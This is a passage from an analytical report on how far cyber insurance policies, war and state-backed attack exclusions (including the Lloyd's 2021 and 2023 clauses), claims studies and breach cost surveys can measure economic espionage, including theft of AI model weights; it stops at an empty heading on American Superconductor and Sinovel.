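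ISO's forms are only part of the market. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. A draft covered nearly two hundred, according to *RAND draft report on cyber insurance sees more exclusions from IoT* (Weber 2018). The study found that policies were more alike than people often assumed. In the version quoted in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier 2017), five policies were enough to identify every topic of coverage, and 13 to identify every topic of exclusion.

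That similarity suggests that a standard form was a reasonable guide to the market at the time. It doesn't show how many insurers excluded trade secrets, and the researchers found that policies often added their own exceptions and conditions. The study, published in 2019, also describes a much smaller market, with American premiums of about $2 billion a year. A large company that negotiates its own wording today could have better terms than either ISO form.

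*Insuring the Unseen* (2025) presents the opposing account. Its author, Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who also works in reinsurance (the business of insuring insurers), argues that the market has mostly overlooked economic espionage rather than deliberately excluded it. He says the obstacle is that insurance exists to restore a policyholder to its position before the loss, so the policyholder has to show damage, which is hard to value when the company still has the information that was stolen.

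Johansmeyer divides an espionage operation into five stages and asks which insurance might cover losses at each. The last column of the table shows what would remain uninsured, based on his account.

| Stage | What happens | Insurance that might respond | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The spies decide what they want | None | No loss yet |
| Recognition | They look for a way in | None | No loss yet |
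| Infiltration | They enter and find the information | Cyber | No claim unless the victim notices |
| Extraction | They take data out, or leave with a plan to return | Cyber and intellectual property | Cyber insurance doesn't pay for the value of the secret |
| Sale | A buyer obtains the secret | Intellectual property | Few companies have the necessary policy |

The victim could notice the operation at the infiltration stage, but it can also go through all five stages undiscovered. A state that wants a secret for its own use may never sell it, so some thefts end at extraction. At that stage, a company with only cyber insurance can recover the costs of responding to the intruder, much as it could after a ransomware attack, but not the secret's value.

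Intellectual property insurance is a small market, separate from cyber insurance, and mostly covers patents, trademarks and lawsuits about them. One product, trade secret value insurance, covers the theft of a company's own secrets. An underwriter in the Lloyd's of London market told Johansmeyer in September 2025 that this business was "vanishingly small" and consisted of a handful of policies. That is one person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, we could learn almost nothing about how often spies succeed even from a complete set of these claims.

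Johansmeyer tests economic espionage against the usual conditions for insurability:

- Insurers need many separate risks, so that the premiums of all can pay for the losses of a few.
- The loss has to be a matter of chance from the insurer's point of view. Johansmeyer thinks this holds even though spies choose their targets, because the insurer can't tell which policyholder they will choose.
- A single event mustn't ruin the insurer. Insurers already pass about 36% of their cyber business to reinsurers and have survived single losses of more than $1 billion in other lines.
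- The price has to be low enough for companies to want the cover.

He concludes that espionage can in principle meet these conditions. To show that some of the harm is measurable, he cites the theft of design files for the F-35 fighter jet between 2009 and 2013, which he attributes to China. Estimates suggest the theft may have cost more than $100 million, and press reports at the time linked rising costs partly to the need to redesign equipment. An insurer could check such engineering bills. But a developer whose model weights were stolen might have no comparable bill, because training a new model wouldn't recover the stolen copy.

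The argument is more convincing for companies in general than for leading AI developers alone. There may be only 5 to 15 leading developers, judging by the expected reach of the EU's code, and their risks aren't independent, because one state could attack all of them through the same software flaw. An insurer could pool them with chipmakers, drug companies and defence contractors, but it would still need a theft rate to decide how much riskier an AI developer was than the others. Insurers can't get that rate from claims while hardly any of them pay for such thefts.

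Johansmeyer is right that nobody has shown espionage to be uninsurable, but the ISO wording, at least on a plain reading, contradicts his claim that the market doesn't specifically exclude it. The exclusion may matter less than it seems, because even without it the insurer wouldn't owe the chip designer its $200 million. None of the six kinds of cover includes the value of a secret. The two accounts differ more about the future, since new products could create records of espionage if insurers merely overlooked the risk.

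One candidate is parametric insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a defined event occurs, such as an earthquake of a certain magnitude. For espionage, Johansmeyer suggests a series of triggers: somebody extracts the secret, the thief can credibly use or sell it, and evidence of its use appears. The insurer would have to verify each step, so every payment would document a successful theft. He acknowledges that independent evidence for these triggers would be difficult to find. Many real thefts would not meet the last trigger, particularly those in which a state used stolen research only inside its own laboratories.

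### Verizon's study of 69,683 claims

The Breach Impact Study, which Verizon based on the CyberAcuView pool, covers 69,683 claims. On 31,502 of them, or 45%, the insurer neither paid anything nor set money aside. Verizon excludes these claims from its analysis of losses. It knows only that the insurer put the loss below the deductible, and there is no breakdown of these claims by type.

An espionage case could easily be among those 31,502. The study's median incident response cost is about $25,000, and a company with a $100,000 deductible would have to spend four times that before its insurer paid anything. A claim rejected because of an exclusion would presumably also appear with a payment of zero.

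Verizon sorts the losses it can analyse into four types. The breakdown uses closed claims, because the final amounts in open ones aren't known.

| Type of loss | What it includes | Share of claims | Share of known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the attacker | Ransoms and money stolen by fraud | About 25% | About 25% |
| Business interruption | Income lost during outages, including outages at suppliers | About 10% | About 22% |
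| Response and recovery | Investigation and data restoration | Almost 70% | About 29% |
| External liability | Lawsuits, regulatory penalties and payment-card fines | 6.4% | 11% in 2023, 4% in 2024 |

None of these types includes the value of stolen secrets. One subtype of loss to the attacker is called "theft", but it means money taken by fraud, such as a payment to a false bank account. Some losses are of unknown type, including 13% of those at companies with revenue below $25 million. These might include a rare insurance payment for a stolen trade secret, but nobody could identify it from the published figures.

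The incident types don't single out theft of intellectual property either. Verizon reports on ransomware, on business email compromise (fraud that uses hacked or imitated email accounts to redirect payments), and on incidents that come through software or service suppliers. At manufacturers, ransomware accounts for 45% of 4,965 claims and email fraud for 18%. That leaves about 1,800 claims with some other cause or none recorded. An intrusion by a state seeking product designs would be among these, along with lost laptops and ordinary data leaks. The study has chapters on five industries and on small businesses, but none on technology companies.

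Verizon warns that its figures cover only insurable losses and are a floor for the true cost. The same warning applies to a finding by the broker Willis, reported in Insurance Journal, that insurance adequately covers more than 95% of average data breach losses. That figure is plausible for the costs that companies put into claims, such as notices and legal fees, but it doesn't show that a company could recover 95% of what a stolen design was worth.

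### What other claims studies record

NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) sorts 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024 by the type of data involved, which could in principle separate claims involving a chip design from those involving a customer list. Personal information accounts for 13% of the claims, health information for 6%, "critical files" for 3% and other non-public data for 1%. The largest group, at 75%, combines other types, unknown types and very small categories.

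No published category is specific to intellectual property, so stolen designs could fall under critical files, non-public data or the large remainder. The first two categories total roughly 400 claims, but a critical file could equally be an accounts database that a ransomware gang had locked. Many claims may also involve no stolen data, since an employee who wires money to a fraudster hasn't necessarily exposed any files.

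The categories for cause of loss have the same problem. Ransomware accounts for about a quarter of the claims, business email compromise for 19%, and a category called "hacker" for 15%. Another 23% have other, unknown or very rare causes. NetDiligence also divides claims into criminal and non-criminal, and at least 97% were criminal in every year. Theft of source code by a foreign intelligence officer would presumably count as criminal, as a ransomware attack does.

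Technology companies made about 5% of the claims, or roughly 520. Of those, 202 involved ransomware, which leaves some 300 with other causes. The published totals don't show whether any of these involved stolen code or research, but someone with access to the original files could read all 300 in a few weeks to find out.

Chubb reports its claims per policy, which the other two studies don't do. From 2020 to 2025, its American policyholders with revenue below $100 million made between 1.1 and 2.6 claims a year for every 100 policies, while those with revenue of at least $1 billion made between 8.9 and 26.2. Chubb doesn't report how many of the claims involved stolen intellectual property.

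The total claim rate depends partly on how often companies are sued, so it doesn't measure how often they are broken into. Chubb's large policyholders in Europe and the UK made only 1.8 to 5.4 claims per 100 policies, fewer than in the United States, although Chubb sets a lower threshold for a large company there, at $500 million. Chubb attributes the gap mainly to the lack of lawsuits by outsiders. In the United States, lawyers bring privacy claims over ordinary website tracking, and these count as cyber claims even though nobody has broken in. In one such dispute, several law firms sent a mid-sized company thousands of demands, and the claims were settled for about $6.5 million. If spies took only a company's own research, those lawyers would have no customers to represent.

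### Who buys cyber insurance

Gilford and Rosenthal cite a survey in which the share buying cyber insurance rose from 47% in 2019 to 61% in 2022. The insured companies aren't a random selection, because insurers ask applicants about their security before selling a policy. Companies with poor defences may have to improve them, pay more or go without.

Most claims also come from companies much smaller than a leading AI developer. NetDiligence's detailed breakdown puts 66% of claims at businesses with revenue below $2 billion, 2% at larger ones and 32% at businesses of unknown size. NetDiligence also reports that 98% of claims come from businesses below $2 billion, but that figure evidently includes those of unknown size. Claims known to come from companies with more than $10 billion in revenue round to 0%, which means fewer than about 50 of the 10,402 claims.

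In Verizon's study, 78% of the claims from businesses with revenue below $25 million have a recorded loss, compared with 48% of all the others. One likely reason is that big companies often bear more of the risk themselves through higher deductibles. Another is that large companies buy insurance in layers, with each policy starting where the one below it ends. If a company notifies all its insurers of an intrusion and the costs never reach the upper layers, the upper insurers record a claim with no loss. These upper layers, called excess policies, account for only 1.5% of claims from the smallest businesses but 20% of those from manufacturers.

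A company can also insure itself, either by setting money aside or by setting up a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that exists to insure it. Johansmeyer reports that the use of captives for cyber risk grew significantly from 2022, after ransomware had pushed up the price of ordinary policies. Captives suit companies with unusual risks that other insurers don't want, such as a developer worried about its model weights.

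How an AI developer insures itself affects what outsiders can learn from a theft. If it bought a policy from a member of CyberAcuView and spent more than the deductible on investigators, the intrusion could enter CyberAcuView's pooled claims data as a response cost. If it paid the investigators from its own funds, no outside insurer would have a claim to record. A captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, might hold a detailed file on the theft, including an estimate of what the secret was worth, but the file would reach a shared dataset only if the captive or its reinsurer contributed it.

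Even a developer with ordinary insurance could decide not to file a claim. To recover a few hundred thousand dollars in investigation costs, it would have to tell an outsider that someone had taken its most valuable research, and the insurer might raise its premium at renewal. A hospital locked out of its patient records has much more to gain from filing one.

### What claims data do well

For losses that insurers do cover, claims are better evidence than most breach reports. Investigators usually finish within weeks or months, but lawsuits and penalties can arrive years later. Insurers follow a case until they close it, and they have a financial reason to estimate the cost of open cases carefully. Verizon checked its earlier figure for the median loss from email fraud, about $50,000, against the pool of claims, and the claims were consistent with it.

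Claims also include incidents that the victims never made public. An AI developer could use them to estimate what a ransomware attack, a fraudulent payment or an outage at a cloud supplier might cost, if it adjusted for its own size. Chubb's claims per policy could help it estimate how often to expect a claim of some kind.

Insurance records, like breach notices, are more complete for incidents that involve personal data. Johansmeyer points out that the cost of notifying customers was most of the insured loss after the breaches at the hotel company Marriott in 2018 and the bank Capital One in 2019. Both losses were among the largest that cyber insurers had paid for a single company. But he thinks insurers would barely have noticed the espionage campaign against at least seven semiconductor companies in Taiwan in 2018 and 2019.

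Insurers could record more about espionage without covering the value of secrets. More than 60% of the claims in Verizon's breakdown include incident-response costs, so an investigator has already examined many of these incidents. If insurers recorded the suspected motive and the kind of data taken, and pooled these records with their policy counts, they could calculate how many policyholders a year discovered a spy and filed a claim. They would need to include claims below the deductible, since an investigation can identify a state intruder without costing enough for the insurer to pay.

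## Do exclusions for war and state-backed attacks remove espionage from loss records?

The wording of cyber policies only partly supports the common explanation that exclusions for state attacks keep espionage out of claims data. A policy may cover some of a company's costs after it finds a spy, such as the investigation, but the insurer could still refuse to pay if the policy excludes attacks by states. One standard clause at Lloyd's of London excludes any copying of data by a state, but most of the others apply only to attacks that are part of a war or do serious harm to a country.

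### The NotPetya disputes

Insurers rewrote their exclusions after an attack that had little to do with espionage. Hackers broke into a Ukrainian accounting software company and used its updates to spread NotPetya, malware that made files unreadable and displayed a ransom demand. It reached the drug maker Merck through a server in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The malware spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia.

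Merck put its losses from the cyberattack at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Merck claimed under 26 property policies, which together covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

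A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and the appeal court agreed in May 2023, when eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million. The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The appeal court held that the exclusion required military action, so it didn't apply to an attack on a civilian software company and its customers, whoever was responsible. Neither court had to decide whether Russia was responsible. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's Supreme Court could hear the case.

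The food company Mondelez sued Zurich in Illinois for more than $100 million over a similar exclusion in its property policy. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Lloyd's of London to exclude state-backed cyber attacks from coverage* (2022), the two sides settled in October 2022, just before the trial ended. The Illinois court therefore never ruled on the exclusion.

Some lawyers reject the reasoning in Merck's case. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, argues that the trial judge read the word "traditional" into an exclusion that didn't contain it and ignored the meaning of "hostile". *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, suggests that an English court might well reach a different conclusion.

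Merck's policies would not have covered espionage anyway, because they insured against the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data and the failure of computers to operate, and secretly copying data causes neither. The ruling matters for espionage mainly because many cyber policies contain similar war exclusions. If such an exclusion requires military action, copying a company's files seems unlikely to trigger it.

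Before NotPetya, Bloomberg Law's *Untested in Battle* (2016) took much the same view of cyber policies. It argued that a war exclusion shouldn't apply to the theft of $10 million through a fraudulent wire transfer, because the theft involved no violence. However, some policies also excluded "acts of foreign enemies", a phrase that the leading American case had not interpreted, and an insurer could try to apply it to spies. These older wordings are still common. Simmons & Simmons report that many cyber war exclusions outside Lloyd's remain close to a text from before the Second World War.

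### What Lloyd's required

Lloyd's is a marketplace where insurers, organised as syndicates, sell cover under common rules. In August 2022 it told them to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, the exclusion had to apply to war and to any state-backed attack that significantly impaired a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It also had to specify whether computers outside the affected state remained covered and how the parties would attribute an attack to a state.

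Lloyd's was concerned about systemic risk, the possibility that one attack could produce more claims than its insurers could pay. In a later notice, *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Lloyd's chief underwriting officer acknowledges that not every state-backed attack creates this risk (Turk, 2024). The theft of one company's secrets normally doesn't, and the minimum requirement leaves insurers free to cover such thefts.

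The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in that market, had already published four model clauses in November 2021. They met "enormous blowback" from brokers and insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023), and the association replaced them in January 2023. All four replacements exclude war but differ in how they treat a "cyber operation", meaning a state's use of computers against other computers or the information on them.

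| 2023 clause | Cyber operations it excludes |
|---|---|
| No. 1 | All |
| No. 2 | Those that are part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, and those that seriously harm a state; the policy covers others only up to a stated limit |
| No. 3 | Those that are part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, and those that seriously harm a state |
| No. 4 | As No. 3, but computers outside the harmed state remain covered if the operation isn't part of a war |

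"Seriously harm" is shorthand for a test that appears in Nos. 2, 3 and 4. Under Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), a state becomes an "impacted state" if an operation has had "a major detrimental impact" on how the state functions, by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities, or on "the security or defence of that state". Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2023) applies nearly the same test but without the exception for computers elsewhere.

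If the parties leave the limit in No. 2 blank, the policy covers no cyber operations, as Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* points out. No. 2 then has the same effect as No. 1.

### When copying became a cyber operation

The first version of Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2021) also excluded every cyber operation, but its definition didn't mention copying. It defined an operation as a state's use of a computer to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information". A company whose files a spy had copied could have argued that the spy had done none of those things. The insurer might have replied that a spy who deletes logs or alters a server does manipulate information. It could have made that argument about the BRICKSTORM intruders, who cloned servers and then deleted the clones.

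Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) clearly excludes espionage by a state because the 2023 version adds "copy" and "remove" to the list of acts. The other three clauses made the same change, but apart from the limit in No. 2, they still exclude copying only if it is part of a war or seriously harms a state. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), the reinsurer's alternative, resembles No. 4 but keeps the older list, which omits copying.

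Johansmeyer claims that insurers have overlooked economic espionage but have not specifically excluded it. That is therefore wrong for policies with the 2023 version of No. 1, though it fits the narrower clauses better.

Most of the wordings on offer at Lloyd's use those narrower clauses. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (September 2025) lists wordings from the association, insurers and brokers by the types that Lloyd's uses to monitor them. Only No. 1 is in the type that excludes all state-backed attacks, and most of the others are in the same type as No. 4. At least six of those keep cover for an operation that affects only the policyholder or a single organisation, even if it seriously harms a state. An AI developer with one of these wordings would have a strong argument against an insurer that tried to exclude the theft of its model weights on the grounds that the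 theft harmed national security.

The list doesn't show how many policies use each wording. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reported that No. 4 was proving the most popular of the revised clauses. Lloyd's could work out how common each type is, because it requires its insurers to report twice a year which types they use, but Turk's notice gives no figures. No. 1 may be more common in other kinds of insurance. Julian Miller, a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, said in Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* that the original No. 1 would suit many policies that include some cyber cover but aren't standalone cyber policies.

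### Deciding that a state was responsible

An exclusion for state operations applies only if somebody can connect the intruder to a state. Under the 2021 clauses, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until it did so, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference, and the clauses provided that "no loss shall be paid" in the meantime. If the government took unreasonably long or never named anyone, the insurer had to prove a state's involvement with other evidence. A company with a spy in its network could therefore have waited months for help paying the investigators.

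The 2023 clauses come in two versions. In the "A" versions, the insurer and the policyholder consider any "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include a government's formal statement. The insurer must still prove that the exclusion applies, but these versions drop the ban on payment. The "B" versions have no wording on attribution. Insurers at Lloyd's need its agreement to use them and must explain how they will decide attribution, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023).

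Under Munich Re's clause, attribution depends first on the government of the impacted state. If that government has made no statement, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference, and if it takes too long or can't decide, the insurer has to prove attribution from other evidence. The older war exclusion in Merck's policies had no procedure for attribution. Merck and its insurers disputed who was behind NotPetya, and the courts never decided the question.

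The required connection to a state also changed. The 2021 clauses applied to operations "by or on behalf of a state", while the 2023 clauses require the state to have carried out, directed or controlled the operation. If freelance hackers steal a company's source code and only later offer it to an intelligence service, the insurer would struggle to use even clause No. 1, because the state may have obtained the code without directing or controlling the theft.

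### Three attacks under the same clauses

Suppose a state carries out three attacks, and insurers can prove it was responsible. In the first, it releases malware that shuts down banks and hospitals in one country and also wipes a manufacturer's computers in another. In the second, its hackers copy a software company's source code without disrupting any systems. In the third, they copy the weights of an advanced AI model from servers in the developer's home country. The table shows whether the exclusion would apply to each attack, leaving aside whether the policy would otherwise cover the loss.

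| Wording | Destructive malware | Copied source code | Copied model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older war exclusion, as read in Merck's case | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| No. 1, 2021 | Yes | Arguably not | Arguably not |
| No. 1, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No. 2, 2023 | Yes | Above the stated limit | Above the limit, or entirely if the theft seriously harms a state |
| No. 3, 2023 | Yes | No | Only if the theft seriously harms a state |
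| No. 4, 2023 | Only if part of a war | No | Only if the theft seriously harms a state |
| Munich Re, 2023 | Only if part of a war | No | Probably not |

The manufacturer keeps its cover under No. 4 because its computers are outside the country the malware brought to a halt. But the exception doesn't apply to an operation that is part of a war. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2017, so an insurer using this clause would probably have argued that NotPetya was part of it.

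Copied source code usually falls outside Nos. 3 and 4, because copying it doesn't stop banks or hospitals from working or weaken the state's defences. F5's case might be an exception, because an insurer could cite the Department of Justice's reason for delaying the announcement, even though that reason concerned publicity rather than the theft itself.

The theft of model weights is harder to classify. An insurer could argue that the thief now has a tool for finding software flaws or planning attacks, which damages the security of the developer's country. The developer could reply that its country has lost nothing, since the original model still works, and that a rival's gain isn't an impact until the rival uses it. The clause also refers to an operation that "has had" a major impact, which favours the developer if the insurer can point only to future dangers.

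Lloyd's original requirement also helps the developer, because it refers to an attack that impairs a state's security capabilities. Simmons & Simmons note that nobody has yet tested how severe the impairment must be or how long it must last. Much of the evidence would also be secret, and a government that believed a theft had weakened its defences might not want to explain how in an insurance dispute.

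Cover could also depend on where the developer keeps its weights. If they are in a data centre abroad and the theft harms only the developer's home country, the theft could still be covered under No. 4, which has an exception for computers outside the harmed state. No. 3 has no such exception.

### How many claims could the exclusions remove?

Even the broadest exclusion affects only espionage costs that the insurer would otherwise have paid. For a group of intrusions that companies have discovered, and treating the factors as independent:

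**paid cases = discovered cases × P(covered costs exceed deductible) × (1 − P(policy excludes all state operations) × P(insurer can prove a state did it))**

Suppose companies discover 100 state intrusions, and 80 of them don't lead to covered costs above the deductible. Those 80 are missing from paid claims with or without an exclusion for state operations. If 10% of policies exclude all state operations and insurers can prove a state's involvement half the time, the exclusion removes one of the other 20 cases. If every policy had the exclusion, it would remove ten. These figures are invented, but the exclusion would have to be very common, and attribution fairly easy, for its effect to rival that of the deductible and the limits on which costs are covered.

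The sums removed would also be small compared with the harm. For the chip designer in the earlier example, the 2023 version of No. 1 would remove only the $400,000 payment towards the investigation.

The dates also support this conclusion. Verizon's Breach Impact Study covers 82 months, and the first 51 came before the Lloyd's requirement took effect. Insurers had older war exclusions and could have used the 2021 clauses before then, but neither clearly excluded copying data.

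The exclusions associated with two of the main sources of claims data are also narrow. CyberAcuView, whose pool Verizon used, has a model policy on the association's list. In policies of that type, according to Turk, the test for serious harm depends on a state responding with force and on broad damage to infrastructure. Chubb's exclusion, as Jenner & Block describe it, requires consequences such as a declaration of war, the use of force or action by the UN Security Council. Stealing one company's code would rarely lead to any of these. But CyberAcuView's members don't have to use its model policy, so some claims in the pool could come under a broader exclusion.

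Outsiders can't tell whether insurers refused any of the zero-payment claims in Verizon's study because a state was involved. Court rulings don't help much yet. In March 2026 Simmons & Simmons described the new cyber policy wordings as "to date, largely untested" and expected disputes to follow, partly because of the conflict in the Middle East.

### Silence, blame and changing wordings

The exclusions could also discourage companies from filing claims. A developer whose policy contains the 2023 version of No. 1 has even less reason than others to file a claim for espionage, because it would probably get nothing back. If it doesn't file, the insurer won't have even a refused claim on record. Insurers sometimes reduce this problem, since according to Simmons & Simmons they may pay for the initial response while reserving the right to refuse the claim later.

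Under a broad exclusion, the policyholder also benefits if investigators can't identify the intruder, while the insurer benefits if they name a state. Microsoft's public filing blaming Midnight Blizzard is the kind of evidence an insurer could use under clause No. 1. A company with that clause might prefer to write "an unauthorised third party", and a coder relying on that statement would have to leave the actor's type and motive blank. The exclusion would then make espionage harder to recognise even in the VCDB, which contains no insurance claims.

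There is no direct evidence that companies write their statements this way, and some have a reason to do the opposite, since a company looks less careless if it was breached by a foreign intelligence service than by a teenager. The incentive is also much weaker under clauses like No. 4, because an insurer can't exclude a quiet theft just by proving that a state was responsible. The broker Marsh pressed for this when it negotiated the wording. Marsh McLennan's *A cyber continuum* argues that attributing an operation to a state should not automatically exclude it from coverage.

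Changes in wording can also distort comparisons between years. An insurer that replaced the 2021 version of No. 1 with the 2023 version would have started excluding copying that it might previously have paid for. Because policies usually last a year, the change would have reached customers as each one renewed. Where coverage depends on when the victim discovers an intrusion, the new exclusion could also apply to a spy who got in before the change. A fall in such an insurer's paid espionage claims in 2024 could therefore reflect the new definition rather than a decline in spying.

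Later changes at Lloyd's matter less for espionage. From July 2024, Lloyd's barred standalone cyber policies without a compliant exclusion. From January 2025, it also barred clauses that covered victims outside the warring countries for cyberattacks in a conventional war, unless the insurer sold that cover separately. An insurer that replaced an old war exclusion with No. 4 to meet the 2024 rule would still cover most quiet theft, but one that switched to No. 1 would not. Comparing claims across these years requires knowing which clause each policy contained, and the published claims studies don't include that information.

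## Can records exposed or dollars lost measure the damage from espionage?

Breach reports usually measure how serious a breach was by the number of records exposed or the money the victim lost. Both measures suit a leak of customer data, because the number of records shows how many people need to be notified or sent a new card, and the company pays most of the costs fairly soon. If a spy copies a chip design or a set of model weights, no personal records are exposed, and a rival may need years to turn the stolen files into a competing product before the victim loses sales.

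These measures also affect estimates of how often espionage happens, because some datasets include only breaches above a certain size.

### IBM's survey of breach costs

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12% from the year before. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a privacy and data protection research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Because every organisation in the study had a breach, the results can't show how often breaches happen.

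IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) relies on estimates from people who know about the breach. They mark each cost on a number line, which keeps exact figures confidential, and Ponemon sorts the costs into four categories.

| Category | What it includes | Average in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigation, audits, crisis management, reports to the board | $1.47 million |
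| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, legal costs, fines, discounts | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Letters, calls, dealings with regulators | $0.39 million |

The first two categories make up 63% of the cost in the 2026 edition, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Lost business could include some of the harm from espionage, since a company may lose customers to a rival that has copied its product. But IBM published the 2026 results in July, less than a year and a half after the study period began, so the total can include sales lost in later years only if somebody predicted them. IBM also counted only cost categories that apply to business operations involving personal information.

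IBM's study leaves out very small and very large breaches. Breaches in the 2026 sample range from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). IBM's definition of a record includes confidential corporate data, but its examples are a customer's entry in a database and a patient's health record, which are much easier to count than a design. If each file counted as a record, the theft of 145 files from Avaya's cloud storage would have been too small for the study. The theft of an AI model's weights might be too small as well, because the weights might fit in a few hundred files regardless of how much the model cost to train.

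In the 2025 edition, intellectual property cost $178 per record and customers' personal data cost $160. At $178 each, even 113,620 records, the most in any breach that year, would cost only about $20 million.

IBM also warns that the sample isn't random, so margins of error don't apply, and that it probably leans towards organisations with more mature security.

### Why does the survey find so much stolen intellectual property?

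Intellectual property was among the stolen or compromised data in 32% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 study, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Security Management gives the same figure, although it misreports the average cost of a breach as $6 million. IBM's 2025 edition gave 33%, down from 43% the year before. That drop doesn't necessarily mean that thieves took less, because Ponemon, which conducts the study, recruits a different set of organisations each year.

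In Ponemon's survey, about 193 of the 602 organisations (32%) reported a breach involving intellectual property, while claims studies barely mention it. Ponemon asks which kinds of data a breach involved, and an organisation can name several. Insurers record the losses they might have to pay for, which seldom include the value of a stolen secret. The same intrusion could therefore appear in the survey as a theft of intellectual property and in the claims as the cost of an investigation.

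Many of the 193 cases probably aren't espionage. IBM reports that 39% of the organisations had a ransomware incident and that attackers used intellectual property as leverage in 31% of those incidents, which would be about 73 organisations. FM magazine reports that human error and IT failures caused 45% of all breaches. If intellectual property was as common in those breaches as in deliberate attacks, they would account for about 87 more cases.

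That leaves about 33 cases, or 5% of the sample, for spies, dishonest employees and every other kind of thief. This estimate is rough, and the true number would be higher if accidents expose intellectual property less often than attacks do. IBM's definition of a breach tends to make the estimate too high, because it includes data that was only "potentially put at risk", while Verizon requires confirmed disclosure.

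Ponemon's survey may still include cases of espionage that appear in no other source. It doesn't collect information that identifies the organisation, so an executive can describe a theft that the company never reported to an insurer or a regulator. But the published figures don't separate these cases from the rest.

### Do breaches with more records cost more?

Analysts sometimes estimate the cost of a breach from the number of records exposed, because the record count is known more often than the cost, as in the VCDB.

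*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compares records exposed and dollars lost in Advisen's collection of cyber events. Only 4,667 events, or 3.5%, had a recorded loss above zero. The paper groups events into 20 industries and 16 types, then compares the number of events, the average loss and the average number of records in each group.

The researchers found no consistent pattern between financial losses and the number of records exposed. Some industries had both large losses and many exposed records, but records stolen in mining, farming and construction had a lower monetary value than those stolen in information and professional services. They concluded that losses weren't directly proportional to the number of records or employees.

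This comparison of averages could miss a relationship between individual breaches within an industry. A few very large losses also dominate the averages. The mean loss was $16.8 million, roughly 160 times the median of about $108,000. The largest 0.5% of losses, about 23 events, totaled roughly as much as all the others combined. The $469 million average for widespread hacking and identity theft comes from only 11 events.

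In a companion paper by the same six researchers, Malavasi and colleagues describe the relationship between records and losses as still under debate. They cite earlier work that found a straight-line relationship between the logarithms of the two:

**log(loss) = a + b × log(records)**

Losses are proportional to records only if the exponent b equals 1. If b is 0.5, a breach with 100 times as many records costs ten times as much. Losses could rise with the number of records without being proportional to it, so the two findings may be compatible.

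The equation doesn't work for the theft of a design that exposed no records, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. An analyst would have to drop the case or enter an arbitrary number, such as one record.

Advisen's dollar figures don't isolate espionage either, because none of the 16 types is theft of trade secrets. Copying a company's source code would probably count as a malicious data breach, which covers stolen personal information and "digital assets". This type had 858 known losses, with a median of $500,000 and a mean of $22 million. The largest type, with 41% of all known losses, involves contacting people or publishing information about them without permission.

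### How size thresholds affect the count

A dataset with a minimum size can make espionage look rare even if investigators found every case:

**recorded rate = true rate × P(measured size is above the threshold)**

Suppose that among 1,000 firms in one year, criminals steal personal data from 100 and states steal secrets from 20. A dataset includes only breaches that expose at least 500 people's records. It captures 60 of the criminal breaches but only the two espionage cases in which spies also took staff files. The recorded espionage rate is 0.2% instead of 2%, and espionage's share of the breaches falls from 17% to 3%. Lowering the threshold to one person would add the cases in which spies took any personal data, but not those in which they took only designs.

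Requiring a minimum loss for inclusion in a dataset has a similar effect. If a company spends $80,000 on an investigation and can't value the stolen research, its measured loss is $80,000. A dataset of losses above $100,000 would omit the case, even if the company later lost a whole product line because of the theft.

Requiring a known loss also removes cases from estimates of how often incidents happen, even though the amount doesn't matter for a count. Malavasi and colleagues model both the frequency and the size of companies' cyber losses, but they use only events with a dollar figure, so their frequency covers only losses that somebody could price. That may be what an insurer needs, but an AI developer that used it as the frequency of theft would leave out nearly every case in which nobody knew what the stolen files were worth.

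The VCDB avoids this problem because its coders can leave the number of records and the cost blank.

### American Superconductor and Sinovel

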